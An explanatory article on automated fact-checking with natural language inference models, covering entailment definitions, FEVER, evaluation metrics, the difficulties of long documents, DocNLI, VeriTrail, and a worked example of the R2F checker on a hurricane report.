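# Automated fact-checking of long documents with natural language inference models

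## Checking a statement against a text

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a claim agrees with a body of evidence. Journalists do this work by hand, and Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, note that a single claim can take a professional several hours or days. The software usually relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI model receives a premise, which it treats as true, and a hypothesis to check against it. In fact-checking, the premise is the evidence and the hypothesis is the claim. The model labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if neither is the case.

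Suppose the premise is this sentence from a local newspaper:

> The Marlby bridge reopened to traffic on 3 May after eleven months of repairs, which cost the county £4 million.

- *The repairs took less than a year.* Entailment, since eleven months is less than a year.
- *The repairs cost the county less than £1 million.* Contradiction, since both figures cannot be right.
- *The repairs finished on schedule.* Neutral. The sentence contains nothing about a schedule, and a reader who finds the hypothesis likely is drawing on something else.

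The entailment holds in only one direction. A reader can't infer anything about a bridge in Marlby from the fact that some repairs took less than a year.

### What counts as following

In logic, one statement entails another if no possible situation makes the first true and the second false. NLI uses a looser sense. Under the usual definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* credits to Ido Dagan and colleagues, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical person who read the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. For example, most readers would accept a fourth hypothesis about the bridge, *Drivers could not use the bridge in April*, but the premise does not entail it in the strict sense, because the county might have opened one lane for a weekend and closed it again.

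*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) describes how textual entailment differs from logical entailment. Readers use background knowledge. From "There are Algerians in Paris" they infer that there are Algerians in France, though logic alone does not place Paris in France. They also draw inferences from what a writer chose not to write. "Most of the passengers survived" would still be true if every passenger had lived, but readers conclude that some died, because a writer who knew that all had survived would have said so. Some logical entailments, in turn, are not textual entailments. A self-contradictory premise logically entails every statement, and a handful of axioms entails theorems that no reader would reach unaided, but neither counts as textual entailment.

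Korman and colleagues also proposed changing the definition to depend on what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring. This matters for fact-checking because, under the older wording, a mistake that most readers make counts as an entailment. Datasets that set their labels by majority judgement have the same problem, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "entailment by democracy": such labels describe how people use language but give no grounds for ruling an inference correct.

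The threshold for entailment depends on the instructions. Under the rules for a Hebrew dataset in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), the hypothesis *must* be true, and "sounds likely" is not entailment. A prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asks only whether the hypothesis is "most likely true". The passengers example would be neutral under the Hebrew rules and entailment under the prompt. Neutral is the least reliable label. It covers both unrelated pairs and pairs in which the hypothesis only adds a detail, and *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) reports that annotators agree on it much less often than on the other two.

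### How fact-checking became an inference task

In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed treating fact-checking as a sequence of language-processing tasks in which a system picks out claims, finds evidence and produces a verdict. Their dataset had 106 claims, far too few to train a model on. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues built from Wikipedia in 2018, made the approach practical. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for instance by negating a claim, swapping one entity for another or making the wording more specific. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

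These labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. Unlike ordinary NLI, FEVER requires the system to find the premise itself, in Wikipedia. For supported and refuted claims, the system must also return the sentences that justify the label. Annotators marked such sentences in evidence groups, each of which is enough to decide the claim.

The annotation rules were stricter than the typical-reader definition. Annotators could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world, so they had to cite evidence for any background fact. To refute "Colin Firth is a Gemini", for example, an annotator needed Firth's date of birth from one page and the dates of the star sign from another. When annotators checked "Shakira is Canadian" against the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer", the recommended label was "not enough information", because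 people can hold two citizenships.

Thorne and colleagues built a baseline system in three steps, and most later systems have kept its shape:

1. Search Wikipedia for the five pages whose vocabulary best matches the claim, giving more weight to rare words.
2. From those pages, take the five sentences most similar to the claim.
3. Join the sentences into one premise and let an NLI model label the claim against it.

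When the researchers replaced the first two steps with the annotators' evidence, the NLI model labelled 80.82% of the development claims correctly. The full pipeline labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, or 31.87% when a supported or refuted verdict counted only if it came with correct evidence. A program that always answered "not enough information" would score higher, at 33.33%, because the test set had equal numbers of each of the three labels and that answer needs no evidence.

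The third label, not enough information, also caused difficulty for the baseline, because claims with that label have no evidence sentences and the researchers had to find premises for them during training. Using random Wikipedia sentences produced a better NLI model when gold evidence was supplied (88.00%) but a worse pipeline, which scored 23.53% on the development set with evidence required, against 32.57% when the model was trained on sentences from the page closest to the claim. Real searches return passages that are on topic but neither support nor refute the claim. The model trained on random sentences had seen few such passages and too often labelled them supported or refuted.

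In a competition the same year, described by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, most of the 23 teams kept the three steps and improved each one. The best entry scored 64.21% on the measure that requires a complete evidence group. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems*, describe retrieval followed by an NLI-style verdict as still the dominant pattern, although some newer systems let the verifier, the model that gives the verdict, trigger more searches.

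### What a verdict asserts

Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one source among many. Guo and colleagues explain more generally that most systems never assess their evidence, so the veracity they report is only agreement with their trusted source. A "supported" verdict means the claim is true only if the evidence is both reliable and sufficient, and FEVER's evidence falls slightly short on both.

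The baseline retrieved two Wikipedia pages, one ranking Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and the other 42nd. The pipeline assumes its sources are reliable and does not weigh one page against the other, so its verdict on a claim about the ranking would depend on which page the search returned. According to *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), systems that check claims against databases also assume their references are reliable. *Attacks by Content* (2025) reports that automated fact-checking has not traditionally included judging sources, though some researchers now propose adding it.

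Missing evidence is harder to detect because it does not appear in the annotations. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no time limit, for 1% of the claims. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence that the experts found. After the competition, volunteers checked sentences that the entrants' systems had retrieved for 618 claims. They found that 87 of these claims had been labelled "not enough information" even though Wikipedia supported or refuted them. The organisers had picked claims that many systems got "wrong", so 87 in 618 is not the dataset's error rate. Still, the label describes the outcome of a search, and a claim that a checker reports as "not supported" may well be true.

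### How a verifier produces a score

Two kinds of verifier are in common use. One is a transformer classifier. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers and recalculates that list from all the other words in the input. The best-known example of the kind used here is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in *BERT* (2018), and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, explain its workings in detail. The program joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the start and a separator between the two texts. Because every word can influence every other, the numbers for "£1 million" in the hypothesis come to depend on "£4 million" in the premise. After the last layer, a small added component takes the list of numbers at the start marker and computes three raw scores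 from it, one per label. (Some versions average over all the words instead.)

A function called softmax turns the raw scores *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 3.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the probabilities are about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Engineers train the network on premise-claim pairs that people have labelled, adjusting it to give the human label a higher probability. This training doesn't force the network to use the premise, so if a claim's wording alone is enough to predict the label, the network can learn from the wording instead.

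A model's probabilities give more information than its most likely label alone. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, point out that sentences that entail a claim with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 would both be labelled entailment, although they offer very different amounts of support. A model that gives a probability of 0.95 may not be right 95 times in 100, so its accuracy at that probability has to be measured separately.

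The other kind of verifier is a general-purpose language model that gets its instructions in a prompt. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave three such models the claim and five retrieved sentences, told them to use no outside knowledge and to watch numbers, units and qualifiers closely, and asked for one of the three verdicts. The models needed no training on labelled pairs. Such models can also return more than a label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines a checker whose model returns a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, the passages it cites and a written justification.

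That confidence is a number the model writes as part of its answer, not a softmax probability over three trained labels. The parts of an answer can also contradict each other. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its justification, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, and it marked the passage as refuting, but it put "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic consistency check then changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

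### Measuring a verifier

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If the evidence shows that 90 of 100 claims are true and 10 are false, a checker that accepts every claim has 90% accuracy but catches none of the false ones.

Precision and recall reveal this because each is calculated for one label at a time. Precision is the share of claims given a label for which that label is correct, and recall is the share of claims that should have a label that are given it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight, so 10 false claims count as much as 90 true ones. Balanced accuracy averages the recall of each label, which here means the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims caught. The table compares the checker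 that accepts everything with one that accepts 80 of the 90 true claims and catches 8 of the 10 false ones.

| | Accepts everything | Accepts 80 of 90, catches 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Recall on false claims | 0% | 80% |
| Precision on false claims | undefined | 44% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 84% |

The useful checker has the lower accuracy. The useless one flags no claims, so its precision on false claims is zero divided by zero, and by convention its F1 on that label is 0. Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't measure what share of a checker's alarms are right. More than half of the useful checker's 18 alarms are false. If only 10 claims in 1,000 were false and its recall on each label stayed the same, its balanced accuracy would still be 84%, but only 8 of its 118 alarms, about 7%, would be right.

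Gaps like this occur in real evaluations. Pavlíček and colleagues report that one configuration reached 65.0% accuracy and 57.6% balanced accuracy on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Usmanova and colleagues warn that accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model.

Even a well-chosen measure reflects the whole procedure, including the rule that turns probabilities into a verdict. In the comparison by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, the best prompted model, Qwen3 8B, reached a macro F1 of 0.79, and the NLI classifier reached 0.32. But the classifier's rule ignored the neutral probabilities, rescaled entailment and contradiction to add up to 1, and returned "supported" or "contradicted" whenever either reached 0.52, leaving "not enough information" for cases where both fell between 0.48 and 0.52. The researchers had tuned that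 threshold on claims that were all either supported or contradicted, while about half of the 2,035 test claims were labeled "not enough information". The rule probably accounts for a good part of the classifier's poor score.

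## Why long documents are hard for NLI models

Most NLI models are trained on very short texts. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a verifier on five standard datasets, including FEVER. The average premise in each dataset was between 17 and 80 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then tested the verifier on contracts that averaged about 2,400 tokens. Business contracts often run to 15,000 or 30,000 tokens, according to Liu, He and colleagues (2026) in *Fast and Faithful*, and regulatory filings can exceed 100,000, about the length of a novel.

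The claim can also be long, since a fact-checker may want a verdict on a whole article. Schuster and colleagues found that scores fell as hypotheses got longer. They suspected that a long hypothesis is more ambiguous because it tends to contain several statements, any of which could be wrong. Splitting the claim helps with that, but the premise is still long.

### Truncation, distraction and distance

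BERT and similar classifiers accept at most 512 tokens. The network compares every token with every other, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the computation. The usual default for longer documents is to cut off the end.

Liu and colleagues measured how truncation affects the detection of unsupported statements. They collected stories, articles and government reports averaging about 17,500 tokens, generated responses based on them, and had a model insert unsupported statements into half of the responses. A verifier with a limit of about 8,000 tokens had to truncate 95% of the samples. It accepted almost everything, rather than rejecting statements for lack of evidence, and caught 6% of the unsupported material. A verifier they had extended to 32,000 tokens caught 55%.

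The longer window helped only partly, since the extended verifier still missed nearly half. In a separate test, the researchers hid a word that the model could recover only from an earlier part of the same text. The extended model, which could take in 32,000 tokens, recovered the word reliably over distances up to about 2,000 tokens but struggled beyond 4,000.

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when the whole document fits in a model's context window. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open language models claims with their gold evidence, the text annotators had marked as deciding each claim. They padded the prompts to between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens with Wikipedia's article on llamas. Accuracy generally fell as the padding grew, and it was lower when the evidence was in the middle of the prompt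 than at either end. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy with the evidence 70% of the way through the prompt was 83% at 2,048 tokens and 64% at 8,192. It scored 62% with no evidence, so the evidence barely helped in the longer prompt. Qwen3-32B held up much better, scoring at least 77% at that position at every prompt length. Real documents are probably harder, because many of their irrelevant sentences resemble the claim, unlike those in the llama article.

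Some claims also depend on sentences that are far apart in the document. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in the same year to expand into healthcare. One passage might mention the first acquisition, another the second, and a third the healthcare strategy, so no passage would support the claim alone.

### DocNLI

Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021), in *DocNLI*, built a large dataset for training models on premises longer than a sentence. They took most of it from other language tasks. SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, pairs paragraphs with questions, and earlier researchers had already turned its questions and answers into statements. The paragraph entails the statement if the answer is right and does not if it is wrong. Three summarisation datasets supplied news articles with human-written summaries, which the researchers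 treated as entailed. To get summaries that did not follow, they corrupted the real ones in one of three ways:

- They masked eight words and let BERT fill the gaps.
- They swapped five names, dates or other entities for different ones.
- They replaced one sentence with a sentence from a text generator.

They also included ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators wrote examples meant to fool the best available model.

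DocNLI merges neutral and contradiction into one label, "not entail", leaving "entail" as the only other label. A verifier trained on it therefore can't tell a claim the document refutes from one it never mentions.

In the first version of the dataset, a model that saw only the hypotheses did better than it should have because it had learned to recognise corrupted text. The final dataset therefore includes training pairs in which a corrupted summary does follow from its premise (the same corrupted summary with one sentence added) and pairs in which a real summary doesn't follow from its premise (a corrupted version of that summary). On the final test set, the hypothesis-only model reached an F1 of 22.0, compared with 19.9 for random guessing.

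The labels are balanced in the 942,314 training pairs, but only about 12% of the 267,086 test pairs are entailed. The researchers report F1, which suits skewed data better than accuracy does. RoBERTa-large, an improved BERT that reads 512 tokens, scored 61.2, while Longformer, which can read 4,096, scored 44.4. This is weak evidence that reading less is better, because the researchers used the smaller version of Longformer, cut its input at about 1,300 tokens and lacked the computing power to tune it properly. Longformer's score also generally rose as they let it read more.

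DocNLI is also less of a long-document test than its name suggests. Most premises have fewer than 150 words because the added pairs use summaries as premises, though many have 150 to 900. The corruptions also change the summaries heavily. The researchers checked 200 corrupted summaries and found none that was still true, which they attributed to the extent of the changes. A summary with one wrong date would be much harder to catch, and none of the three corruption methods is designed to produce one.

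### Whole documents, chunks and single sentences

Verifiers commonly take a long premise whole, cut to fit the input limit, in fixed-size chunks, or one sentence at a time.

Using the whole document keeps all the context, but it exposes the model to the distraction that Bernardelle and colleagues measured, and it is expensive if the system makes a separate call for each claim. Truncation is the cheapest option. It can work on news articles, whose main facts tend to come early, but it misses a termination clause on page 40 of a contract.

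Chunks and single sentences fit any model and bring the premise closer to the length of those in the training data. The compute needed grows in proportion to the document's length, and the highest-scoring passage shows a human checker where to look. But splitting the document loses the connections between passages. Metropolitansky and Larson use the pair "John began his career at Company A. He later worked at Company B." If a chunk boundary falls between the two sentences, the second no longer identifies who "he" is.

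Chunking also creates a statistical problem. A system that checks a claim against many passages usually keeps the highest entailment score it finds, so one mistake on an irrelevant passage can decide the verdict. Suppose a model wrongly finds support in 1% of irrelevant sentences, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false match in a document of *n* irrelevant sentences is

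$$1 - 0.99^n$$

The probability of at least one error is about 55% for 80 sentences, the average length of a contract in Schuster and colleagues' tests, and nearly 100% for a novel. A model with an excellent error rate on sentence pairs can therefore be useless on a book.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, avoid choosing a chunk size by using five at once. They split the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, 31 chunks in all, and score each claim *c* against every chunk *k*:

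$$\text{score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

The two maxima can come from different chunks. A claim that one chunk strongly contradicts gets a low score even if another chunk seems to support it, and a claim that no chunk addresses scores near zero. Checking a claim takes at most 31 passes through the model. But the chunks grow with the document, and the researchers describe their main test articles as 700 to 800 words long. Even the smallest of the 31 chunks of a 118,000-token novel would have more than 7,000 tokens, so the problem of length would remain.

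Another remedy, described in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), is to check a claim against overlapping chunks and then have a second judge evaluate it against the context as a whole. In one worked example, every two-sentence chunk is labeled insufficient, and the claim is accepted only after the second judge combines three sentences from different chunks.

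### Letting the NLI model pick its own evidence

Schuster and colleagues tested how well a model trained on sentence pairs handles longer texts without retraining, first by giving it whole DocNLI premises. For hypotheses of at most 20 tokens, performance stayed high even when premises were much longer than any in the training data, but it dropped sharply around the model's input limit, where truncation began.

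One method for longer documents runs the NLI model on each sentence separately and uses the scores to find relevant evidence. A similarity search might return a sentence such as "We discuss later whether the repairs finished on time", which resembles a claim about the repairs but neither supports nor refutes it. An NLI model can score that sentence as neutral, so the method can skip it. The simplest version compares the highest entailment score with the highest contradiction score across all sentences. The larger score decides the verdict, unless neither exceeds 0.5, in which case the method returns "neutral". A second version, reranking, joins the *K* most entailing and the *K* most contradicting sentences into one short premise and runs the model again, so that a single input contains the evidence on both sides.

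On DocNLI pairs with a short hypothesis and a premise of more than 512 tokens, the simple version raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.41. The harder test was ContractNLI (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a dataset that pairs 17 fixed hypotheses, such as whether the recipient may copy confidential information, with each of several hundred contracts. Annotators labelled each hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned, and marked the passages that decided the label. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for entailment and contradiction. SpanNLI is Koreeda and Manning's own model, trained on contracts to find the evidence and predict the label together.

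| Model | Trained on contracts? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SpanNLI, large version | yes | 0.595 |
| Sentence model, highest score | no | 0.415 |
| Sentence model, reranking with *K* = 5 | no | 0.528 |
| Sentence model, highest score | yes | 0.637 |
| Sentence model, reranking with *K* = 1 | yes | 0.639 |

A sentence-level model not trained on contracts scored close to a model built for them, and a little training on contracts put the sentence model ahead. The trained sentence model's score rose to 0.895 when it was given the evidence marked by annotators. That figure excludes the "not mentioned" cases, which have no evidence, so the increase overstates how much the score drops when the model must find the evidence itself. Even so, the model was much better at judging a contract clause than at finding the right one among 80 sentences.

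The method scores each sentence alone, so it can miss sentences that matter only in combination. *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* (Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan, 2024) addresses this with a model trained on DocNLI. Testing every combination of *N* sentences would take 2^*N* runs, so the system starts with the single best sentence and keeps adding the one that raises the entailment probability most, until the gain falls below 0.3. On documents of about 130 sentences, it beat standard search methods when each system could cite up to four sentences (F1 of 0.50 against 0.39 for the best of them), but did worse when each could cite only one. The search still stops too early if two sentences help only as a pair.

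### Whole books and 1,479 news articles

By 2024 some language models could take in a whole book, but early results on checking claims about one were poor. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) describes NoCha, a benchmark of paired claims written by readers of novels. The two claims in each pair are nearly identical, but one is true and the other false. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so one that labels every claim true scores zero. In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 67.4%, far below human readers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.5%, and training it on 16,000 synthetic claims about other books raised that to 32.2%. *SynClaimEval* (2025) found that training on longer documents improves checking of long ones, though one of the two models it tested, Qwen, still did worse on some tests after training.

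Metropolitansky and Larson compared the approaches directly on two datasets. One has 734 claims from AI-written summaries of 22 books, which average 118,000 tokens each. The other has 560 claims from AI-written answers to questions about 1,479 news articles, which total 1.19 million tokens. People labelled each claim as supported or not.

Their own method, VeriTrail, relies on both kinds of text having been produced in a chain of steps. For instance, a program had summarised pieces of a book and then summarised the summaries. VeriTrail starts with the texts that fed directly into the final output and has a language model pick out, by number, the sentences that strongly imply that all or part of the claim is true or false. The software discards any number that matches no sentence, so the model cannot invent a quotation. The model then gives a verdict on the claim based on that evidence. The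 process repeats one step further back each time, until it reaches the original text or the model has rejected the claim a set number of times in a row.

The rival methods were three entailment systems, a similarity search that passed the 15 most similar chunks to GPT-4o, and two models that read everything at once. Each entailment and search method's score comes from the setting that worked best on the same data, which inflates the score. VeriTrail's scores here also come from GPT-4o. "Caught" is the share of unsupported claims that the method rejected, and costs are in dollars per claim.

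| Method | Books: macro F1 | Caught | Cost | Articles: macro F1 | Caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops at one rejection | 74.0 | 86.5% | 0.90 | 76.6 | 89.8% | 1.22 |
| VeriTrail, stops at three | 84.5 | 70.8% | 1.20 | 79.5 | 55.9% | 2.12 |
| Search, 15 chunks | 69.6 | 69.8% | 0.12 | 75.1 | 57.5% | 0.04 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (entailment, 32,000-token chunks) | 62.2 | 60.4% | – | 72.1 | 43.3% | – |
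| Gemini 1.5 Pro, everything at once | 61.1 | 31.2% | 0.38 | 49.8 | 70.1% | 3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, everything at once | 60.7 | 17.7% | 0.06 | 62.9 | 29.1% | 0.54 |
| AlignScore (entailment, 350-token chunks) | 59.6 | 61.5% | – | 60.4 | 55.1% | – |
| INFUSE (entailment, selected sentences) | 40.5 | 82.3% | – | 20.0 | 100% | – |

Models did badly when given everything at once. On the books, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 98.7% of the supported claims but also more than four fifths of the unsupported ones. The articles exceeded its context window, so for each claim it was given a random selection of about 80% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the opposite error on the articles, rejecting more than half of the supported claims. INFUSE, which adds sentences to its evidence until the model becomes more likely to label the claim neutral, rejected nearly every claim on the articles, so its perfect accuracy on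 unsupported claims doesn't show that it can distinguish them from supported ones. Plain search cost a few cents and came within five points of the best macro F1 on the articles.

A checker that receives a suspicious article from outside has no earlier drafts to trace, so it matters which part of VeriTrail improved its results. The researchers tested this by replacing the model's sentence selection with similarity search while still tracing through the drafts. On the books, this hybrid did worse than plain search, which suggests that the gain there came mainly from careful sentence selection, a step any checker can copy. On the articles, both parts helped. When the researchers varied the number of sentences per prompt from 20 to 320, selection worked best with 40 for the articles and 160 for the books, though on the books the differences were under three points and the test covered only six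 titles.

The remaining mistakes often involved context. VeriTrail rejected a true claim about Nike's sales in North America because it picked out the right line but missed the heading several lines above that named the region. It also rejected the claim that a novel weaves together the stories of three women, because the links between them are subtle and spread through the whole book.

### What newer models do

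*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini on full ContractNLI contracts. On one claim from each of 30 contracts, asked twelve times in four formats, accuracy ranged from 76.4% for GPT-6-Astra to 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. On one claim from each of 93 further contracts, Sonnet scored 84.7% and the three other models tested scored between 75% and 81%. These figures are three-way accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the F1 scores of 2022. An average contract of a few thousand tokens fits easily within these models' input limits, so those limits cannot explain the remaining errors.

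Repeating the question was of limited use in finding wrong answers. Sonnet gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 of the 93 claims, and was wrong on six of them. The format also affected some models' accuracy. When asked for all 17 verdicts in one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 11 points less accurate on the target claim if that claim's verdict came last instead of first, although with 30 claims the size of that effect is very uncertain.

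For much longer texts, the 2026 results come from question answering, a related task. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on extra-long documents, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 39.8% of questions correctly from the extracted text. It was among the strongest models at combining information, but it recognised only 66.8% of the questions that had no answer in the document, against 83.6% for GPT-5.2. This is a serious weakness for fact-checking, where the equivalent error is finding support that isn't there.

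Checking documents passage by passage is also still unreliable. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) reports on successive versions of a system that answers questions about books. One version tested every retrieved passage against every condition in the question. It retrieved more of the required sections than its predecessor, but it cost five times as much and gave worse answers, partly because the verifier rejected correct passages whose wording differed from the question's. A later version dropped the summaries of the book and did worse on questions about why the story is arranged as it is, so the developers put them back.

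The case for giving the verifier less text is stronger for reports. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, splits retrieved documents into chunks of about 1,000 tokens and checks claims against them. Giving the verifier only the chunks most similar to the claim cut token use by more than 80%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The chosen configuration uses two chunks, so the verdict depends on whether those two contain the relevant evidence.

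## A document-level checker worked through

R2F (Retrieval, Reading and Fusion; Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) checks long claims against long evidence documents. It makes the comparison easier by splitting the claim into sentences, retrieving evidence for each one, scoring each sentence against its evidence, and combining the scores into one verdict. Its classifier is weak by today's standards, but recent systems keep the same three steps and use stronger models for the scoring.

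### A report with one wrong date

The paper's main example is a pair from DocNLI, the dataset that merges the neutral and contradiction labels into "not entailment". The premise is a newspaper article about Hurricane Andrew, and the claim is a five-sentence report of the same events.

| | Claim sentence | Where the article covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Gulf coast is on alert after Andrew hit southern Florida, killing at least eight people and leaving 1.2 million homes without electricity | The opening sentence, and a much later one about a power company's customers |
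| 2 | Gusts reached 165 mph | A sentence on the storm's arrival in Florida |
| 3 | "It is the fiercest hurricane to hit the US in 1989" | A sentence that ranks it as "one of the fiercest in the US in decades" |
| 4 | Andrew might flood New Orleans or hit offshore oil facilities | Two sentences, one on each danger |
| 5 | President Bush authorised federal disaster assistance | A sentence with almost identical wording |

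Wang and colleagues attribute the pair's "not entailment" label to the words "in 1989". *Preliminary Report Hurricane Andrew* (Rappaport, 1993) dates the storm to 16 to 28 August 1992. The wrong year is a typical false detail. Nearly everything else in the pair's report matches the article, so a model that compared the two texts for overall similarity would score them as very similar.

Sentence 3 is less clear-cut than it seems. The excerpts of the article printed in the paper contain no year, so they neither support nor contradict "in 1989". The sentence also overstates the article's claim by calling Andrew "the fiercest" instead of "one of the fiercest". A checker with three labels might reasonably answer "not enough information", but DocNLI has only two labels, so it doesn't need to distinguish unsupported claims from contradicted ones.

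### Retrieval

The software splits the claim into sentences $H_1, \dots, H_m$ and the article into sentences $P_1, \dots, P_n$, then scores every article sentence for relevance to each claim sentence. Wang and colleagues tried three scores: word overlap, BM25 (which gives rare words more weight), and the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Their default was ROUGE-1, a word-overlap measure from a family that Lin introduced in *ROUGE* to grade automatic summaries against human-written ones.

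Sentence 3 has 11 words. Eight of them also occur in the 25-word article sentence about the fiercest hurricanes. The overlap is therefore 8/11 of the claim sentence and 8/25 of the article sentence, and the F1 of those two shares is

$$\frac{2 \times 8}{11 + 25} \approx 0.44$$

Changing "1989" to "1992" would leave this score the same, since the article sentence contains neither. Searching by word overlap works well for checking false details because a sentence that copies its source but changes one fact still resembles the source, so the search returns the passage needed to check it.

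Paraphrase is harder. Most of sentence 1 closely follows the article's opening, but its last part, about homes without electricity, corresponds to a distant sentence about customers "without power". Word overlap and BM25 found both passages, but both embedding models tested missed the second. An embedding represents the whole sentence, so a detail in a small part of it has little influence on the search.

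The system keeps the five highest-scoring sentences and puts them in the order they appear in the article. The order can matter, since the sentence about oil facilities begins with "It" and a reader needs the earlier sentence about New Orleans to know that "It" refers to the hurricane.

Five sentences also make a short premise. Yin and colleagues report that articles in one of DocNLI's main sources average 766 words and about 30 sentences. At that rate, five sentences come to roughly 130 words, which together with the claim usually fit within the 256 tokens that Wang and colleagues allowed, however long the article is.

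If a claim sentence appears word for word in the premise, R2F counts it as entailed and skips the other steps. This is usually safe, but an article may quote a false statement to rebut it, and a claim that copied the quotation would pass.

### Reading

The verifier is RoBERTa, which reads each claim sentence joined to its five evidence sentences. As in other classifiers of this kind, a small added network (the MLP, or multilayer perceptron) works from the list of numbers $h_i$ at the start marker, but here it computes one raw score instead of three. The sigmoid function then converts the raw score into a credibility score between 0 and 1:

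$$\hat{y}_i = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_i)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A high score means that the evidence probably entails the sentence. One score is enough because there are only two labels.

All five evidence sentences go into the same input, so the model can combine them. To accept sentence 1, for example, it needs information about the deaths from one passage and about the power cuts from another. Wang and colleagues later annotated some long texts by hand and found that about 47% of the claim sentences needed more than one evidence sentence.

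### Fusion

A text follows from a premise only if every sentence in it does. R2F therefore uses the lowest sentence score as the score for the whole text:

$$\hat{y}_{HP} = \min(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2, \dots, \hat{y}_m)$$

The verdict is "entailment" if this score is above 0.5. Suppose the five sentences about Andrew scored 0.96, 0.94, 0.08, 0.91 and 0.99. The minimum is 0.08, so the system rejects the report, and a human checker can see that sentence 3 caused the rejection. If the system used the average instead, the score would be 0.78 and it would accept the report.

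DocNLI has labels for whole texts but none for individual sentences, so the researchers trained the reader and the fusion step together on the document label $y$, which is 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\, y \log \hat{y}_{HP} + (1 - y) \log (1 - \hat{y}_{HP}) \,\right]$$

The paper's version of this formula omits the minus sign that PyTorch's *BCELoss* documentation includes. Without it, reducing the loss would make the predictions worse. For the hurricane report, *y* is 0, so a score of 0.08 gives a loss of 0.08. If the model had overlooked the date and the lowest score had been 0.91, the loss would have been 2.41.

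Only the lowest-scoring sentence affects the minimum, so each training pair directly adjusts the score of just one sentence. In an entailed text, training raises the weakest sentence's score, which is always right because every sentence in such a text should score high. In a text that is not entailed, training lowers the weakest sentence's score, which may be the wrong one to lower. If the model had scored sentence 4 below sentence 3, training would have lowered the score of an accurate statement about New Orleans. The method depends on the entailed texts to correct such mistakes.

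The researchers compared the minimum with two other rules. One takes the minimum of the lists $h_i$, position by position, and computes a single score from the result:

$$h_{HP}^{j} = \min(h_1^j, h_2^j, \dots, h_m^j)$$

The numbers in the combined list can come from different sentences, so it no longer shows which sentence was wrong.

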